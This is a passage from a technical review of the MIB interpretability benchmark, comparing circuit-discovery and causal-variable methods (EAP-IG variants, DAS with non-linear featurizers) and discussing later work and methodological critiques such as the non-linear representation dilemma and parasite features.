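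The search assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when a helpful path and a harmful path share their last few components, because their effects can cancel and the search would then drop both before separating them.

The benchmark requires edge scores, so each edge gets the sum of the scores of all paths that use it. This last step loses some of the precision that motivated the method.

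The circuit that Brunello and colleagues found for GPT-2 contained 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the edges in the one that Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. Finding most of the known components is weak evidence by itself, since a search that returned the whole model would find all of them. Replacing a path's contribution with its counterfactual value, instead of deleting it, raised CPR on GPT-2 from 0.72 to 2.24, but agreement with the hand-found circuit improved only slightly.

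### The scores

The findings paper's baselines come from the public test set, so a fairer comparison uses the private scores that Mondorf and colleagues report for EAP-IG-inputs on the three compulsory settings. Each cell gives CPR (higher is better), then CMD (lower is better).

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs, public set | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
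| EAP-IG-inputs, private set | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Munich, parallel | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Munich, sequential | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Munich, hybrid | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Technion | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Milan | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid has the best CPR in all three settings, though it ties with the parallel ensemble in one. It averages 1.83 against the baseline's 1.59, and most of that lead comes from GPT-2. Its lead of 0.04 on MCQA means little, because each test set for that task has only 50 examples. The parallel ensemble scored 0.99 on the public set and 0.79 on the private one, so changing the examples can move a score by 0.20, five times the hybrid's lead.

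On CMD, the hybrid and the baseline both average 0.03, and the baseline is slightly better in two of the three settings. Mondorf and colleagues also write that the parallel ensemble brings "consistent improvements", but on the private set its average CPR equals the baseline's and its average CMD is slightly worse.

The Technion entry looks weaker here than in the findings paper. Against the private baseline, it ties on GPT-2, is slightly behind on CPR for Qwen on IOI, and does worse on both metrics on MCQA. It was the only entry to go beyond the compulsory settings, with results for nine of the eleven model-task pairs. In five of the six extra settings, its CMD is within 0.01 of the best public baseline. The exception is Llama on MCQA, where its CMD is 0.45 and plain EAP's is 0.09.

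Milan's method nearly matched exact edge patching on GPT-2, which had a CPR of 2.30. On Qwen, it did only a little better than random circuits, which have a CPR of about 0.28. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in the deeper model. A lower threshold would find more, at a cost that grows exponentially. (The findings paper puts Milan's CMD of 0.54 in the column for Llama on arithmetic, but Brunello and colleagues list it as Qwen on MCQA, which fits the settings they entered.)

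A more serious problem is that the teams' measurements don't agree. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines on the public set, and they ask readers to take their public scores "with a grain of salt". In tests by Nikankin and colleagues at the Technion, EAP-IG with ordinary greedy selection had a public CPR of 2.49 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 in the benchmark paper. That is higher than the Munich hybrid's public score of 2.23. For Gemma on IOI, the Technion baseline was 5.62 and the published one 3.20. The Technion team does not explain the gap. Implementation details can change CPR by more than any of the new methods did, so scores can be usefully compared only within one team's setup or on the official leaderboard.

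Nobody compared the methods' compute use either. The hybrid needs three gradient methods, 1,000 training steps and a search for good settings on each model and task, so plain EAP-IG may be the better choice when compute is fixed. Arad and colleagues caution that an empty cell doesn't prove a method needed too much compute, since a team may have run out of memory or time.

### Later work on the same measurements

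A method with a high score may still find a different circuit when the data is resampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for the EAP family on three models and three tasks, including IOI. They resampled each dataset 100 times, found a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges.

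Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. The choice of method settings also mattered. In a small Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averaged over examples and which replacement values it used produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09.

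However, many of these circuits were tiny and did not work well. The Llama circuits for IOI had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples. Variation is unsurprising in circuits this poor, and the result may not hold for the much larger circuits that dominate MIB's scores. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap under resampling and treating a circuit as stable only if that overlap averages above about 0.8, which still seems sensible.

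Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) went back to the scoring stage in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and found a systematic reason why gradients miss important edges. An attention head divides its attention between words in shares that add up to 1. Suppose it attends equally to two words that carry the same information. If you suppress one, its share goes to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient for each word is therefore near zero, although suppressing both would change the answer.

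Their method, GIM, is EAP with a modified backward pass. It flattens the attention shares when it computes gradients, so that the two effects no longer cancel. It also treats the model's normalization factors as constants. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary gradient counts that input twice. On the public test set, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 over the eleven settings, against 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. It takes about as much computation as plain EAP.

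GIM's CMD was only comparable to EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is in telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which does not affect CMD. They also object that a method's CMD gets worse when it correctly finds harmful edges, because those edges then enter the circuit and lower its faithfulness. The Technion team required a minimum share of positive edges to address the same problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD instead, for Llama, and concludes that another modified gradient method, RelP, also works well on edges.

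By September 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard had an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up had 1.95. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained one score per edge. At each training step, they picked a circuit size at random, partly patched the lower-scoring edges, and adjusted the scores to increase the correct answer's lead. Because all sizes were equally likely, this is close to training on CPR itself, so a very high CPR is expected.

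It also means the circuits favour the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model does, which makes them poor descriptions of how the model reaches its own preference. Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for having no upper limit and giving most of the weight to large circuits. They add a measure that counts how often a circuit favours the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight.

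Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, confirmed the overshoot for GPT-2 on IOI. Their method, JuntaLearner, deals with backup components, which take over when the main ones fail. In GPT-2, the main attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads become active when the main heads are patched. Patching the main heads reduced the correct answer's lead by only 0.14, while patching the backups reduced it by 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When the researchers held later components at their original values to stop them compensating, patching the main heads reduced the lead by 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

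JuntaLearner patches many sets of components while holding some later components fixed, and learns which sets matter most. On MIB's public test set, one untuned run had a better CMD than the leaderboard's top method. It also did better on a test that MIB leaves out, in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the circuit itself and measured how much performance the model lost.

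## Finding causal variables: one team's entry and its results

Only Lea Hirlimann and colleagues at LMU Munich entered the causal variable track. They extended distributed alignment search (DAS), the strongest baseline, in two ways. Their results are harder to interpret than the circuit scores, because a method that learns how to patch a model may create the variable instead of finding it in the model.

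### How DAS works

DAS looks for a variable along directions in an activation, meaning fixed combinations of many of its numbers. It learns these directions by gradient descent, as Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues describe in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). For the carried 1 in addition, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a base input and a counterfactual input, and save the activation from the same layer and token position in each run. Call these $h_b$ and $h_c$.
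2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the axes without stretching anything. The numbers in $Rh_b$ and $Rh_c$ are the features.
3. Replace the first $k$ features of the base input with those of the counterfactual.
4. Rotate back and let the model finish its computation.
5. Adjust $R$ to make the answer that the human-readable account predicts more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

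Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{\top}\big(m\odot Rh_c+(1-m)\odot Rh_b\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for the swapped features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, let $h_b=(5,0)$ and $h_c=(0,5)$, and let $R$ rotate them to $(3,-4)$ and $(4,3)$. Replacing the first feature of $h_b$ with that of $h_c$ gives $(4,-4)$. Rotating back gives $(5.6,\,0.8)$, so patching one feature changed both numbers in the activation.

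The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance. Wu and colleagues' own version, Boundless DAS, learns it together with the rotation.

### The two variants

Hirlimann and colleagues' first method adds an MLP to the training of DAS. Arad and colleagues give its equations in the findings paper:

$$h=\text{GeLU}(W_u x),\qquad \hat{x}=\tanh(W_d h).$$

The learned matrix $W_u$ expands the vector $x$, and $W_d$ shrinks it again. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards 0, while tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. According to Arad and colleagues, the MLP lets the method learn dependencies that individual directions don't cleanly separate.

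The team also writes that the MLP is active only during training. This matters because BlackboxNLP's call for submissions required an invertible featurizer, and GeLU can turn two different inputs into the same output. If the team discarded the MLP after training, presumably only a rotation remained, as in ordinary DAS.

The second method drops the MLP and passes the rotated features through tanh alone. Arad and colleagues write that this still allows "rich feature interactions", but tanh acts on each feature separately and maps different values to different results. If you apply tanh, swap some features and then undo the tanh exactly, you get the same patch as without tanh. So the tanh can help only by changing how training proceeds, for example if the method puts the squeezed features back into the model without undoing the tanh. The findings paper doesn't explain this step.

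It is unclear how many features the team swapped, how long it trained, and whether ordinary DAS would have done as well with the same settings. The team's own report might contain the answers. Arad and colleagues cite it as *Exploring the Impact of Non-Linear Modules on Distributed Alignment Search*, but it is not in the workshop's proceedings, and a search for its title finds no public copy.

### The scores

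The table gives interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that change the output as predicted. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy at the best layer.

| Model and variable | DAS | Tanh only | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, city's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama, city's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama, city's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
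| Llama, carried 1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |
| Llama, position of the right answer | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| Llama, letter of the right answer | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
| Qwen, position of the right answer | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Qwen, letter of the right answer | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

On RAVEL, the task about cities, the tanh-only method beat DAS by 9, 12 and 9 points on the three attributes. For each attribute, its average over all layers was higher than DAS's best single layer. With 1,000 test examples, gaps this large are unlikely to come from chance differences between examples. However, Arad and colleagues list only one test set for RAVEL, while every other task has a public and a private one, so the team may have been able to see the data behind its best results.

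On multiple choice, the gains ranged from 0 to 4 points, or at most about two of the 50 test questions. On the carried 1, the tanh-only method scored one point lower than DAS. The team entered nothing for Gemma, ARC or IOI.

The only large gains over DAS are on one task with one model. Arad and colleagues write that both methods "achieve significant gains over DAS across tasks and models", but they report no significance test. In the five settings where both variants were entered, the MLP variant averaged 79.0 and the tanh-only variant 78.8, though they call the MLP variant the best-performing method.

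If both final featurizers are rotations, ordinary DAS could in principle have found the same ones, so its baseline score on RAVEL was probably well below what it can reach. The useful finding would then be a better way to train DAS, and the scores would not be evidence that Llama stores facts about cities non-linearly.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Arad and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to flexible featurizers, which is that they can find features the model doesn't have. They cite Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, who proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets five assumptions:

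- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if you ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory but consider it realistic in practice.

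The 13 + 25 example shows why the result holds. Every input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation, compute the carry itself, and put it in a new feature. If we then swap in a carry of 1, the inverse map has to turn "13 + 25, but with a carry" back into an activation, and it can produce one that makes the network answer 48. The patch therefore passes the test even if the network never computes a carry.

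Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. They used reversible neural networks of varying complexity as the maps. In the first experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With the most complex map, the researchers reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. In a trained network, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. That difference disappeared with the non-linear map.

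The second experiment used IOI and several Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training. Rotations gave near-perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

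Some networks appear to store information non-linearly, and a rotation would miss it, so that last result is not enough reason to allow only rotations. A restricted map may miss real variables, while an unrestricted one can find any variable, real or not, and there is no principled way to choose how much to restrict the map.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the Munich methods if their final featurizers are rotations. A rotation can't identify the input sum and compute a carry from it. An MLP that the team removed after training can't do this during the test either, although it can still affect which rotation is learned.

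### Rotations can mislead too

A rotation can still pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAS can link two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output. Its example is a made-up grammar rule in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but a model may well have one direction that reflects the subject's gender and another that controls whether the verb is plural.

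Suppose the gender value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the verb value is −1 for both, where negative verb values produce "is". If DAS swaps a feature that lies halfway between the gender and verb directions, patching from "the woman" into "the man" changes $(-3,-1)$ to $(0,2)$, and the model prefers "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the patch changed both values.

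A rotation can carry over at most half of the difference along one direction to the other, but a map that can also stretch has no such limit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that invertible linear maps can find these "parasite features" under fairly general conditions, and that rotations can under stricter ones. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the features was enough to make the false grammar rule work in a Pythia model.

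The method also worked for the benchmark's carried 1 in Llama, where ordinary DAS had done poorly. In the most effective layer, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which normal addition would not require. When they removed both directions from the activation, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

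The small drop is not conclusive, because other components may compensate for the missing directions, and Llama may store a carry in a non-linear form. But it means a high score on the carried 1 would not have been enough to show that the Munich team had found it.

RAVEL offers some protection because half of its prompts are about an attribute that the patch should not change. But it would not rule out a patch that linked a signal for the city's continent to a separate direction controlling the continent in the answer. The findings paper reports no test for this.

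*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) identifies another problem, which comes from the training objective. DAS is normally trained to make the predicted answer as likely as possible, so it can learn a patch that pushes the output harder than the model's own activations do. Copying the whole activation just before the output reproduces the model's answer to the counterfactual, with median accuracies of 93–97% across models. DAS patches reached 96–100%, although they replaced only part of the activation. With a squared-error objective, the medians were 86–94%. Accuracy often doesn't reveal the problem, since it was significantly higher for DAS in only 555 of the 1,103 cases where the patch's effect was too large.

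### Replies and controls

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply to the 2025 theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger also helped create DAS and the benchmark. All three accept the theorem and compare it to an old philosophical argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. They are even willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under a very complicated map, since the map lets you control the network.

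They argue that such a map may lack explanatory value. A good explanation should predict what the model does on inputs researchers haven't tried, and there is little reason to expect this from a map that relies on features foreign to the way the model works. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as price comparisons in a different currency.

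An experiment in the 2025 paper supports them. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy on IOI was low. The benchmark's private IOI set also uses new names, so a map of this kind might have scored poorly there if anyone had entered one. But new examples of the same sort are not always enough, because the parasite features also worked on held-out test data. A stronger test would also change the form of the task.

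Arad and colleagues ask for "more controls" to make sure a featurizer isolates something in the model instead of learning the variable itself, but don't prescribe any. They compare this to a problem with probing, where the trained classifier can memorize the answers. Sutter and colleagues list remedies from the earlier debate about probing, including measuring how much a probe can memorize and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity.

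The most informative control for the Munich entry would be to repeat the training on a Llama with random weights. A high score there would mean that the method can produce the result even when the model has learned nothing. Training ordinary DAS with the same number of features and steps would show whether the non-linear modules helped.

### Later work on the benchmark

Researchers have continued to use the benchmark's causal variable tasks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents MFA, an unsupervised method that divides the space of activations into regions and describes each with its own centre and local directions. On RAVEL, it beat two other unsupervised methods, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, by 3 to 16 points. In five of six cases, it also beat a supervised method that learns which neurons to swap. On multiple choice with Gemma, it nearly matched that method.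 These are validation scores, so they can't be compared directly with the contest's.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) covers multiple choice, the easy part of ARC, addition and RAVEL, and compares its method with DAS. The method relies on a list of possible outputs for each task. For addition, the list contains the sum with the carry and the sum without it.
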